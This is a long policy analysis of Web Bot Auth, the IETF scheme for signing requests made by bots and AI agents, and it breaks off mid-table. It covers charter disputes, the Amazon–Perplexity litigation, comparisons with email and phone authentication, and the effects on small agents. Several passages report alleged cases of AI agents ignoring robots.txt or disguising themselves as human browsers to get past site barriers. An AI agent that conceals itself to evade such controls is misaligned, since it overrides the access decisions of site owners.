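Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before the IETF had agreed on what it was for. The IETF created an exploratory group in June 2025, and it met on 21 July. An automatic summary of that meeting, *webbotauth* (2025), lists talks from Cloudflare, the BBC, Vercel, Google and OpenAI. Many participants thought the IETF was a good place for the work. They also complained that the problem statement was vague and disagreed about whether it should cover AI agents.

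The charter that the IETF approved on 23 October 2025, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers agents acting for users, along with search crawlers, training crawlers, web archivers and link checkers. It excludes ways to distinguish human visitors from bots that don't take part, so even a finished standard would leave sites to deal with unsigned agents by other means.

The argument continued after the charter was approved. When the new working group met in Montréal on 4 November, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted it to define the problem before considering solutions, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The chairs dropped their planned detailed presentations and went back over the background instead.

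Part of the disagreement was about whether sites need to identify bots. Thomson described a reputation problem, in which a site wants to give better service to bots it has reason to trust. Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without endangering anonymous browsing, and had little interest in what happened to the bots. These aims lead to different designs, because only the first requires bots to have a lasting identifier. Alissa Cooper asked whether identity was just a poor proxy for a bot's behaviour. Aaron Parecki asked whether the group should deal only with crawlers.

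David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter and that another exploratory meeting might have been wise. IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*, two slides from after the meeting, proposed writing a requirements document and possibly revising the charter. In early September 2026, the charter was still the first approved version.

Meanwhile, the group missed its deadlines. It was supposed to send two specifications to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves IETF standards, by 30 April 2026: one on how bots authenticate themselves, and one on how they provide further information about themselves. An operational guide was due by 31 August. The group didn't adopt its first document, Meunier and Major's signing draft, until 1 September.

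The scope dispute had also led to a competing proposal, by Rescorla, for authenticating bots anonymously. The IETF (2026) agenda for 22 July 2026 allotted 40 minutes each to the signing draft and Rescorla's proposal.

Adoption gives the working group control over changes to the signing draft. The group still has to agree on the text and send it to the steering group, and it hasn't adopted the separate draft on Signature Agent Cards. Companies have deployed the protocol without waiting, but they built on different versions, which is why Cloudflare's format for the Signature-Agent header differs from the one in the current draft.

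### What a missing signature means

People's browsers don't sign their requests, and neither do most bots. Meunier and Major therefore warn that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is automated, human or trying to evade detection. They add that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, though sites may still do so.

This is right when the site knows nothing else about the request. But a missing signature can be informative if the request claims to come from a particular operator and the site knows how often that operator signs.

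Suppose the airline receives 1,000 requests whose User-Agent header names Tripfinder. Of these, 900 are genuine and 100 come from impostors who can't sign as Tripfinder.

- If Tripfinder signs 10% of its requests, 910 arrive unsigned and 100 of those are fake. The chance that an unsigned request is fake is 11%, barely more than the 10% for all 1,000 requests.
- If Tripfinder signs 99%, only 109 arrive unsigned, and 92% of those are fake.

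When operators sign only some of their traffic, the signatures help sites confirm genuine requests but give them little help in spotting fakes. Segura similarly concludes that because Meta signs few of its requests, DataDome still needs to recognise the rest by examining the visiting browser's characteristics.

A missing signature is useful to a site only if the operator signs nearly all its requests and says so publicly. Google does neither for now. It signs some requests and tells sites to treat the signature as supplementary. That is sensible during an experiment, because if Google signed only a small part of Google-Agent's traffic, a site that blocked every unsigned request in that name would turn away mostly genuine requests.

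### Agents in the user's own browser

An agent that works inside a person's own browser is harder to recognise than one on a company's servers. Perplexity's browser, Comet, shows why. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how its optional Assistant shops on Amazon:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. Comet, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
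3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers reply with instructions about where to go next, and Comet carries them out.

Amazon receives the page requests from the user's own computer, with the user's IP address and login cookies. Loosemore observes that software can sometimes infer from behaviour that such a visitor is automated, but can't reliably determine whether the customer authorised it.

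Perplexity, Comet's operator, could in principle sign these requests, but each method has a drawback. If every copy of the browser contained the same private key, any user could extract it and sign as Perplexity. A separate key for each user would avoid this but would let sites track people, which is why Meunier and Major advise against personal keys. Perplexity could instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request from there. It would then see the address of every request it signed, and the browser would have to wait for a signature before each of the dozens of requests that a single page can require.

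Loosemore's diagram of the checks a service should make includes the rule "No signature, no entry". That rule can work on a separate channel for agents, but on an ordinary website it would lock out every human visitor. For agents that don't declare themselves, a service has to rely on Loosemore's other safeguards, such as spending caps and fresh confirmation. It should treat a login session as evidence of who controls the account, not as proof that a person is making the requests.

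### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, based partly on a test. Cloudflare set up new websites that search engines hadn't indexed and used robots.txt to forbid all bots from reading them. It then asked Perplexity questions about the sites, and the answers included details from the forbidden pages. In the same test, ChatGPT's bot read robots.txt and stopped, and Cloudflare saw no other bots try to fetch the pages afterward.

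Perplexity replied that its software fetches a page when a user's question requires it, which it considers different from crawling the web to build a collection. It also said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with requests from Browserbase's remote browsers.

The first part of the reply is an argument about what robots.txt should cover, and it contains no denial that Perplexity obtained the pages. The second part matters more for signatures because it is about who sent the requests. If Browserbase had signed every request from its browsers, Cloudflare could have separated that traffic from the rest, but it could not have traced the traffic to a particular customer.

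The test compared how two companies responded to a refusal on a few specially made sites, so it can't show how much of either company's traffic was undeclared. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots, so it had an interest in the result, though anyone could have repeated the basic experiment.

### Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has not yet clarified whether an agent must identify itself to a website. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity disguised its Comet browser as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising.

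On 9 March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while a case continues. According to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), the order would have barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order on 4 August.

The federal hacking law punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission. The appeals court found that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using Comet's Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions, which the court didn't regard as entering Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges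 also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws on the evidence so far, which does not give agents permission to conceal themselves. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The result might also be different for an agent in a remote browser, because the operator's own machines contact the site.

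On 10 September, the appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement was about which computers contacted Amazon's, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling relied on Perplexity's servers not contacting Amazon's directly.

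Amazon had blocked Muse from its store the evening before, after Meta refused its request to remove the store from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. After that, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking the store's conditions of use.

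Amazon blocked Muse about three weeks before Segura first saw a signature from it, so unsigned agents can sometimes be detected. It is not known whether the block prompted Meta to start signing. A signature would resolve Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself, but not its objections about login details or about Muse scraping account data. It would also make Muse easier to block. An operator that expects a site to refuse its agent has little reason to sign, unless the law or a contract requires it to.

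### Does any law require agents to sign?

No law in force appears to require an agent to sign its web requests, and signing is optional under Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major put regulatory compliance first among the reasons for agents to identify themselves, but don't name a regulation there.

Existing disclosure laws mostly protect people who might mistake a machine for a person. A California law in force since 2019, for example, forbids using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial nature in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Union's AI Act requires certain AI systems to tell people they are dealing with AI. Neither law was written for an agent that fetches a page from an airline's server without interacting with a person.

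Contracts may go further. Constantin notes that Amazon's September moves against Meta and Perplexity both rely on contract law instead of hacking law. A site could make signing a condition of use for agents, and the appeals court's remark about terms of service suggests that this condition could bind the site's users. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on the ruling alongside McCarthy, worries that people could face serious legal risk if they had to check every site's terms before visiting. A signing requirement would make this worse. If the airline adopted one, Nadia could break it just by using an agent that doesn't sign, although she doesn't control the operator's keys and probably can't tell whether it uses them.

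## Did signing make email and phone calls more accountable?

Agents have signed web requests for less than two years, too short a time to show whether signatures make operators behave better. Email and telephone networks have used signatures for longer. The IETF published a standard for signing email in 2007, and American phone companies have had to sign calls since 2021. On both networks, senders could originally claim to be anybody, as they still can in the User-Agent header of a web request.

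### What an email signature attests

A sender can write anything in the From line of an email. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a 2007 standard, the sending server signs the body and some of the headers, including the From line, and names a domain in a new header. The receiving server checks the signature using the public key in that domain's DNS records. If the signature is valid, the domain has taken responsibility for the message. The message may still be dishonest or unwanted, and the signature doesn't identify the person who wrote it.

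The signing domain can also differ from the one on the From line. Suppose a swindler puts bookings@airline.example on that line and signs the message as swindler.example. The DKIM check succeeds because the signature is valid for swindler.example, but the recipient sees only the airline's address.

A later system called DMARC deals with this by requiring the domain on the From line to match one that has passed either DKIM or SPF, an older check in which a domain lists the servers that may send its mail. The owner of airline.example can also publish a policy asking mail servers to deliver, set aside or reject messages that fail, and can receive reports about them. A policy of rejection can stop the swindler from using the airline's exact domain on the From line, but the swindler can still register airline-bookings.example, sign messages from there and pass every check.

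Criminals sometimes get a reputable domain to sign for them. In April 2025, phishers put their own text into a genuine security alert that Google sent to an account they controlled, then forwarded the alert to their victims. A DKIM signature doesn't cover the address a server delivers the message to, so Google's signature was still valid. This is a replay attack, like copying a signed web request and sending it again.

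### What changed when Google and Yahoo required authentication

In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication on mail to Gmail addresses. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, published in October 2023, reported that unauthenticated messages had since fallen by 75%.

Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders on 1 February 2024. Google defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. According to Demand Gen Report's *Google & Yahoo Implement New Bulk Sending Rules* (2024), these senders must authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%.

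Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's results for 2024. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the 65% and 265 billion figures describe the same mail, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Valimail, which sells email authentication, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or a DMARC policy in the first sixty days of the year, though some of them would have done so anyway.

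None of these figures measures spam. A spammer who started signing would improve Google's first two numbers without sending any less spam. The complaint limit suggests that Google and Yahoo expected this, because they would hardly need one if authentication kept spammers out. Authentication lets them count complaints against a domain, and senders have a reason to keep that count low because their mail may not be delivered otherwise.

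DKIM had been available for almost 17 years by then, so it seems fair to credit the two companies with much of the rise in authentication. Google's figures don't establish whether the rules also reduced unwanted mail.

### How phone companies sign calls

Caller ID used to be as easy to fake as the From line of an email. The American remedy is a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, describes them in detail in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). The caller's phone company signs the calling number and adds its name and a letter (A, B or C) showing how much it knows about the caller. The signature travels with the call, and the recipient's phone company checks it.

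To sign calls, a phone company needs a token from an administrator and then a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities, whereas a mail server or web agent can just publish a key. An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), makes the rules for tokens and certificates.

The table combines the FCC's definitions with figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects data from hundreds of phone companies that use it.

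| Level | What the phone company asserts | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | 8.0% | 7.8% |

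Even a correct A rating on a phone call shows only that the number is genuine. A scammer who rents a number from a phone company can qualify for that rating. The FCC acknowledged in October 2025 that call authentication often doesn't show people who is calling.

### How many calls and robocalls arrive signed

In September 2025, 38.0% of the calls in TransNexus' data arrived with a signature, an 18-month low according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). By August 2026, the share had risen to 54.8%, the highest TransNexus had recorded. The August figures for the three attestation levels add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.

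Many calls lose their signatures on the way because STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology, and some calls cross older equipment. TNS (2025), which sells call analysis, found that 86% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2024, while the signed share among other carriers fell by nearly 25%. CDNs that rewrite signed requests cause a similar problem for Web Bot Auth, though a CDN can change its settings more easily than a rural phone company can replace its switches.

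The share of robocalls that arrive signed is harder to find. TransNexus instead publishes the share of calls at each level that are robocalls, but its table allows an estimate. Out of every 1,000 calls, about 5.4 are robocalls with an A, 2.2 with a B and 6.2 with a C. So among signed robocalls with a known level, roughly 39% carry an A, 16% a B and 45% a C.

TransNexus also reports that 3.2% of "all calls" were robocalls. If that includes unsigned calls, about 43% of robocalls arrived with one of the three levels, compared with 47.5% of calls overall. Knowing only that a call was signed would then be of very little help in judging whether it was a robocall. If TransNexus meant all signed calls, its figures don't show whether robocalls were signed less often than other calls.

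The attestation level is more informative than the signature alone. A call signed with a C is almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one signed with an A. But a phone company that blocked every call with a C would mostly block ordinary calls, many of them from abroad.

### Phone companies that vouch falsely

Each company chooses its own letters, and some choose badly. The FCC cites the caller-identity company Numeracle, which estimated that 48% of illegal calls had an A. This is higher than the estimate from TransNexus' data, but it counts illegal calls instead of robocalls. The FCC also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B.

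The clearest evidence comes from calls with invalid numbers. No customer can have the right to use a number that doesn't exist, so an A on such a call must be wrong. TNS found that in the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers put an A on about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with 57% for smaller carriers.

In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A rating to 3,978 robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice and a faked number. Lingo later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. Such cases are rare. The FCC says that STI-GA has permanently withdrawn companies' signing tokens on its own initiative only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data, never for false signing. Some companies corrected their signing after complaints, though.

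A phone company was far more likely to lose its token for not paying a fee than for vouching for a scammer. In 2025, STI-GA withdrew the tokens of 99 companies that hadn't paid their fees and another 99 that hadn't supplied the revenue data used to calculate those fees. It later reinstated 60 of the 198 (STI-GA, 2026).

### Complaints

Most complaints about unwanted calls go to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. These totals come from the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) and are for fiscal years ending in September.

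| Fiscal year | All complaints | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million |
| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million |

Large phone companies had to start signing by 30 June 2021, so the timing of the first big fall suggests that STIR/SHAKEN helped. But the FCC set up its database of phone companies in the same year, and carriers were also getting better at blocking calls. The totals don't show how much each change contributed, or why robocall complaints rose by 46% in 2025, when signing was still compulsory.

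Complaints are also an imperfect guide to the number of calls, since people may tire of reporting them. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates the number directly and includes lawful robocalls such as appointment reminders. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports that the total for the first ten months of that year rose by less than 2%, far less than the 46% rise in complaints. The monthly figure had risen to just over 4.25 billion by the following June, according to *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). The signed share of calls rose over roughly the same months, so more signing evidently doesn't guarantee fewer robocalls.

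### Removing companies from the network

The FCC's strongest tool is its Robocall Mitigation Database. Every phone company must report in it whether it has adopted STIR/SHAKEN and what it does to stop illegal calls. Other companies may accept calls directly only from those in the database, so the FCC can effectively cut a company off from the American phone network by removing it (*FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2025).

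The FCC has used this power on a large scale. Roth Jackson's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes an Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers* reports that the agency gave 2,411 companies until the end of December 2024 to correct their entries. In August 2025 it removed 185 companies, and three weeks later it removed 1,203 more. On 2 September 2026 it removed another 14 and gave other carriers two days to start blocking their calls (FCC, 2026).

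Most of these companies lost their place over deficient paperwork. The 14 had ignored orders to correct their entries, and the FCC didn't accuse them of signing falsely in its announcement. The Digital Solutions case is closer to a penalty for conduct, because the company had also failed to deal with suspected illegal robocalls, according to Keith (2026) in *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*.

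The removals had little effect on who could sign. STI-GA checked more than 2,000 companies that the FCC had listed for removal and found only 52 that might have to lose their tokens. By the end of 2025, seven had lost them. Some companies had a second entry under an affiliate's name, and others quickly filed a new one that met the rules.

Dishonest companies can come back by the same route that honest ones use to fix a mistake. In *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the FCC asks whether companies should have to provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, before they can file. A company returning under a new name would then have to persuade a bank to issue one.

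The main difficulty seems to be stopping the culprits rather than finding them. The call-conferencing company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. Signatures let investigators see who put a call on the network without asking each carrier along the route. But the companies further along often keep accepting the calls, and Numeracle points out that carriers earn money from the volume of traffic they handle.

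In May 2026, the FCC proposed making phone companies investigate the companies whose calls they accept, and making STI-GA look for false signing without waiting for a formal complaint. A group of state attorneys general also wants stricter vetting (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies*). Regulators and the industry have barely tried penalties for false vouching, so the phone network's record doesn't show that such penalties fail.

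### How far the comparison applies to agents

Web Bot Auth resembles email more than the phone network, because operators publish their own keys and a valid signature reveals as little about their intentions as DKIM does about a sender's. But Web Bot Auth has no equivalent of DMARC. A missing signature is useful evidence only if an operator signs nearly everything and says so. Mail domains do this through a DMARC policy, but the draft Signature Agent Card has no field for such a promise. If it had one, the airline could safely reject unsigned requests that claim to come from Tripfinder.

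Cloudflare is the closest equivalent to Gmail for agents, but it would find compulsory signing harder to enforce. Gmail can require authentication because mail providers sign messages for their users, which browsers don't do for web requests. Gmail can also identify bulk senders by counting the messages from each domain. An unsigned agent that imitates Chrome provides no domain by which Cloudflare could count its requests, so Cloudflare has to detect the agent before it can require a signature.

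Gmail's users also report spam with one click, which gives Google a steady measure of each sender's conduct. Websites have no common button for reporting an agent that hoards seats. A CDN could build one for its customers, which might improve accountability more than further work on the signature format.

The usual objection to the phone comparison, that phone companies are licensed and few while anyone can register a domain, is only partly right. The FCC's database has over 11,000 entries, and the FCC considers its rules to apply whether or not a company holds a licence. About 1,900 companies could sign calls at the end of 2025. To join them, a company needs a revenue form on file, an industry company code and a database entry, but the FCC complains that nobody checks whether it is a legitimate business.

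Joining still costs more than buying a domain. The smallest phone companies pay STI-GA $450 a year. Someone who wanted 50 signing identities would pay at least $22,500 a year in fees, compared with about $500 for the 50 domains that a seat-hoarding agent might buy. A higher price deters some abuse but also burdens honest newcomers, and the FCC's trouble with companies that return under new names suggests that $450 isn't enough to deter them.

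The larger difference is that a removed phone company is cut off, because carriers must refuse its calls and it has no other way onto the network. An agent that loses Cloudflare's Verified label can still visit sites that don't use Cloudflare, or stop signing and try to pass as a person.

Browser platforms could fairly easily adopt one reform from the phone network by giving each developer a separate key. Phone companies could once have their calls signed with another company's certificate, much as developers who use Amazon's AgentCore browsers appear to share Amazon's key. The FCC ended this with an order in 2024. A contractor can still do the technical work, but each phone company must choose the attestation level itself and sign with its own certificate. More than 550 companies joined the signing system in 2025, most of them between June and September, and investigators can now see which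 company put a call on the network.

The problem with the A, B and C levels could also arise in schemes where operators vouch for their users, such as Visa's protocol. A merchant that receives an agent's declaration that Nadia has approved a $412 purchase has to trust it, much as a phone company has to trust an A on an incoming call. Visa can remove an agent from its registry for false declarations, and merchants will learn how far to trust the declarations from how often Visa does so.

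## Does signing shut out small, new or anonymous agents?

Suppose a consumer group suspects that the airline shows different fares to different visitors. It writes a small program, Farewatch (also invented), that looks up the same twenty flights every hour and records the prices. If Farewatch signs its requests, the airline can recognise and refuse it, or show it fares that make the airline look good but that nobody else gets. If Farewatch doesn't sign, the airline may block it as an unidentified bot.

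Daniel Gillmor raised much the same case at the IETF working group's meeting in Montréal in November 2025, using Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, instead of Farewatch. According to minutes from the IETF (2025), Samuel Schlesinger found the scenario "very compelling" and said that enabling a site to block Consumer Reports would be a bad outcome. Kevin O'Connor expected signing to have a negative overall effect on the web.

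### How optional signatures could become compulsory

Small agents can lose access even if nobody requires signing. Suppose the airline recognises 50,000 bot requests a day: 30,000 from large agents that bring it customers, 1,000 from small agents it has no objection to, and 19,000 from unwanted scrapers. If nobody signs and the airline can't tell these groups apart, it would lose 31,000 useful requests by blocking all bots. Once the large agents sign, it can exempt them and block the rest. It then loses only 1,000 useful requests, and 95% of what it blocks is unwanted. The airline now has less to lose by blocking the small agents, even though they behave exactly as before.

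Sites can already do some of this, because the largest operators publish their IP addresses. Signing extends it to large agents on rented servers, so it would speed up an existing trend.

A newcomer that signs may still be at a disadvantage. According to the IETF minutes, Mark Nottingham warned that bots could become centralised because their reputations build up over time. Suppose the airline lets an agent with a year's clean record fetch 6,000 pages an hour and a new one only 60. The established agent can read 100,000 pages in under 17 hours, while the newcomer needs more than 69 days. A search company that started under those limits would find it hard to compete, however good its software was.

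Alissa Cooper told the same meeting that commercial operators would be fine and that the group should worry about independent, well-meaning ones with few resources. Gillmor thought sites and bots would keep trying to outwit each other whether or not some bots signed their requests. In that case, the main effect of Web Bot Auth would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

Some agents can't earn a good reputation with a site because the site objects to their purpose. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, give three examples of bots that sites might single out:

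- Government sites might block bots that track what law enforcement is doing.
- Employment or housing sites might block bots that look for discrimination.
- Shops might block bots that compare prices.

These bots have reason to avoid being recognised even if they always behave politely. Rescorla and Barnes also want people and groups to be able to collect web pages anonymously with automated tools, whatever their reasons.

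### Which uses of signatures people dispute

In the draft, Nottingham lists the reasons a site might have for authenticating bots and notes how controversial each one is, without taking a position on whether the working group should support them all.

| What the site wants to do | Does it need to know who is behind the bot? | Is the use disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop bots from overloading it | No | Not very |
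| Control which bots may enter | Yes for lists of named bots, but not necessarily for conditions such as payment or nonprofit status | Yes |
| Give bots different content | Usually | Probably, if the bot hasn't agreed to it |
| Audit what a bot does | Not always, though later uses of the data may require it | No |
| Separate bots from people in its statistics | No, unless it wants more detail | No |
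| Recognise services it uses, such as uptime monitors | Yes | No, but the use may fall outside the group's charter |

The two disputed uses are the ones that would hurt Farewatch. People who object to access control fear that an authentication standard could lead to every bot having to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce new bots. They also worry about people who read the web through accessibility tools or their own agents. If a tool fetches pages through its maker's server and rewrites them for a blind user, a site that blocks the tool because it looks automated also blocks the user.

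Altered content is harder to detect than a refusal. Nottingham cites anecdotal evidence that sites more often reduce or change content for bots they distrust than add content for bots they trust, and that some hide prices. Farewatch could therefore collect a month of false fares without seeing an error. A bot that looks like an ordinary browser would probably escape this treatment, which gives watchdogs a reason not to sign.

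Hardly anyone objects to sites auditing signed bots, but the audits also give a site the records it needs to block a particular bot, which is a disputed use of signing.

Some objectors see bots as a check on powerful sites. Nottingham replies that some bots have disproportionate power over sites too. A local newspaper that wants to refuse a large AI company's crawler is the weaker party, and a reliable signature helps the newspaper.

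### The objections to Cloudflare's program

Many critics worry less about the protocol than about who decides which signatures count. An August 2025 essay from Agent Community calls signing each request the right long-term approach but objects that Cloudflare's curated program, with its application process and traffic thresholds, puts new or niche agents at a disadvantage. At the time, Cloudflare also removed bots from its list when they became inactive and restored them when their traffic resumed. A research crawler that runs for one week every six months might therefore have to begin each run unlisted.

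The essay also criticizes Cloudflare for supporting only one type of key and fewer features of the signature standard than other software might. These limits make the system easier to run at Cloudflare's size. But when a signature fails Cloudflare's checks, a small operator is less likely than a large one to have an engineer who can work out why.

Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* describes the signed-agent program as an index of crawlers and agents that Cloudflare would approve as trusted. Guests on a panel hosted by the podcast network TWiT, including Lou Maresca and Shoshana Weissman, criticised the program as overreach. TWiT's account of the discussion warns that Cloudflare could become a universal certificate authority for web agents. Operators publish their own keys under Web Bot Auth, so Cloudflare isn't literally a certificate authority, but an operator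 that needs Cloudflare's label similarly depends on its approval.

Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* is about Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers, not about signatures. It argues that large companies will pay for access while academic researchers and small startups lose it. It also quotes the executive director of Common Crawl, which maintains an open web archive, as saying that removing content from such archives could "kill the open web". A signature wouldn't help an archive much here, because a site that refuses crawlers can refuse a signed one just as easily.

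Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* accuses Cloudflare of trying to become a toll booth for public information. Bright Data sells web data, so it would lose business if more sites blocked crawlers. The independent critics, who don't have that financial interest, make a similar argument.

### The replies and what they depend on

Signing is optional and costs little more than a domain, which Farewatch's owners could afford. But it is optional in practice only if sites such as the airline's accept unsigned bots. Cheap, optional signing also doesn't help an agent that has to stay anonymous. Meunier and Major accept this and say their protocol is the wrong one for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself.

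Defenders can also argue that small operators gain the most from signing, since they usually rent servers and can't build a reputation on IP addresses. Nottingham expects identification by some other means to let them compete on more equal terms. This is the best reply because it compares signing with the current situation, which is already bad for small operators. At Montréal, Thibault Meunier said fair access for different kinds of bots was one of the aims.

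Small operators get this benefit only if verifiers take account of keys they haven't seen before. Cloudflare ignores a key until its operator registers, so at Cloudflare's sites a small operator has to apply to the company instead of paying for a stable address. Applying is much easier than buying addresses, but the operator still needs Cloudflare's permission.

Any site can fetch the keys and check signatures itself, so no site has to accept a CDN's judgement, and Cloudflare can't stop other verifiers from recognising Farewatch. But if the airline is behind Cloudflare, Cloudflare's filter may stop the request before it reaches the airline's server. The airline would have to make an exception for Farewatch, which it is unlikely to do for a program that checks up on its prices. Other site owners might be glad to admit Farewatch but never change Cloudflare's default of blocking unverified bots.

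The draft can't stop a site from blocking unsigned requests because most of them are unwanted. The airline that blocked 20,000 unsigned requests could do so without proof about any one of them. This weakens the defenders' final argument, Meunier and Major's point that the draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

Of these four replies, only the point that signing costs little holds regardless of what sites and CDNs do. The protocol probably helps a small operator that is willing to be identified, provided that verifiers treat unknown keys fairly, but it offers little to a watchdog whose work depends on not being recognised.

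### What the charter promises

The WebBotAuthN Working Group's early *DRAFT Charter* called for "particular attention" to barriers that the group's work might create for new bots and sites. It also said the architecture shouldn't introduce new "choke points" around bot identity.

The charter the IETF approved is milder. It acknowledges that the new methods can add burden to bots and sites, and says the group will consider this, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". An intermediate IETF draft already had this wording. The approved text no longer mentions newcomers, or identity as a possible choke point.

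The change probably matters less than it seems. Both versions limit only what the group designs, which doesn't include Cloudflare's verified-bot program. Even the stricter text wouldn't have stopped a CDN from keeping a private list of approved agents, though it would have given objectors a firmer basis for opposing a standard that depended on such a list.

The early version also ruled out sharing bots' reputations between servers, and the approved one rules out tracking or assigning them. This prevents the IETF from creating an official blacklist, but it also means the group won't give Farewatch a neutral way to carry a good record from one site to another. CDNs can carry such records privately between their own customers' sites, which makes their programs more valuable.

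Both versions promise that the group's operational guide, which is now overdue, will also cover the effects on "the openness of the web".

### Proving membership without a name

Rescorla and Barnes propose a technical alternative in Anonymous Bot Authentication. An agent uses an anonymous credential to prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. An organisation called an anchor approves the group's members.

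The design relies on Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE), a more general system for people's browsers as well as bots. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) describe its parts in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*. They work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, and Meunier is also an author of the Web Bot Auth draft, so the two approaches aren't rivals. Each site has a moderator, software that checks credentials and sets limits. The site can run it or leave that to another company.

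An agent gets access in these steps:

1. The operator registers with an anchor, which checks it against a published policy. The policy might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.
2. The anchor gives the agent an endorsement, a signed statement that it meets the policy. The agent can use the same endorsement at any number of sites.
3. When the agent visits a new site, the moderator asks for a credential and indicates which anchors it trusts.
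4. The agent replies with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid endorsement from a trusted anchor. Such a proof convinces the recipient that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The moderator never sees the endorsement, so it can't compare it with the anchor's records.
5. The proof includes a one-time marker, which cryptographers call a nullifier. It depends on the site's domain name and the current period, such as a day. If the agent uses the endorsement twice at one site on the same day, the marker is the same both times and the moderator refuses the second attempt.
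6. The moderator issues a credential with a usage limit, such as 1,000 requests.
7. The agent presents the credential when it makes a request. This uses the credential up, and the moderator can return a new one with a smaller allowance. The cryptography keeps the moderator from recognising the new credential when the agent presents it.

The agent makes one zero-knowledge proof and then presents the credential many times. It could in principle skip the credential and send a proof with every request, but general-purpose proofs take far more computing and bandwidth than these credentials.

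The marker in step 5 still has a problem. Rescorla and Barnes note that MoLE's version doesn't appear to depend on the site's identity. If so, an agent might be able to use its endorsement at only one site in each period, which would make it useless for a crawler.

### An example with two agents

Suppose Farewatch and Tripfinder's agent both have endorsements from the same anchor, called the Guild. The airline runs its own moderator and allows 1,000 requests a day for each endorsement.

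| Time | What happens | What the airline learns from the credentials |
|---|---|---|
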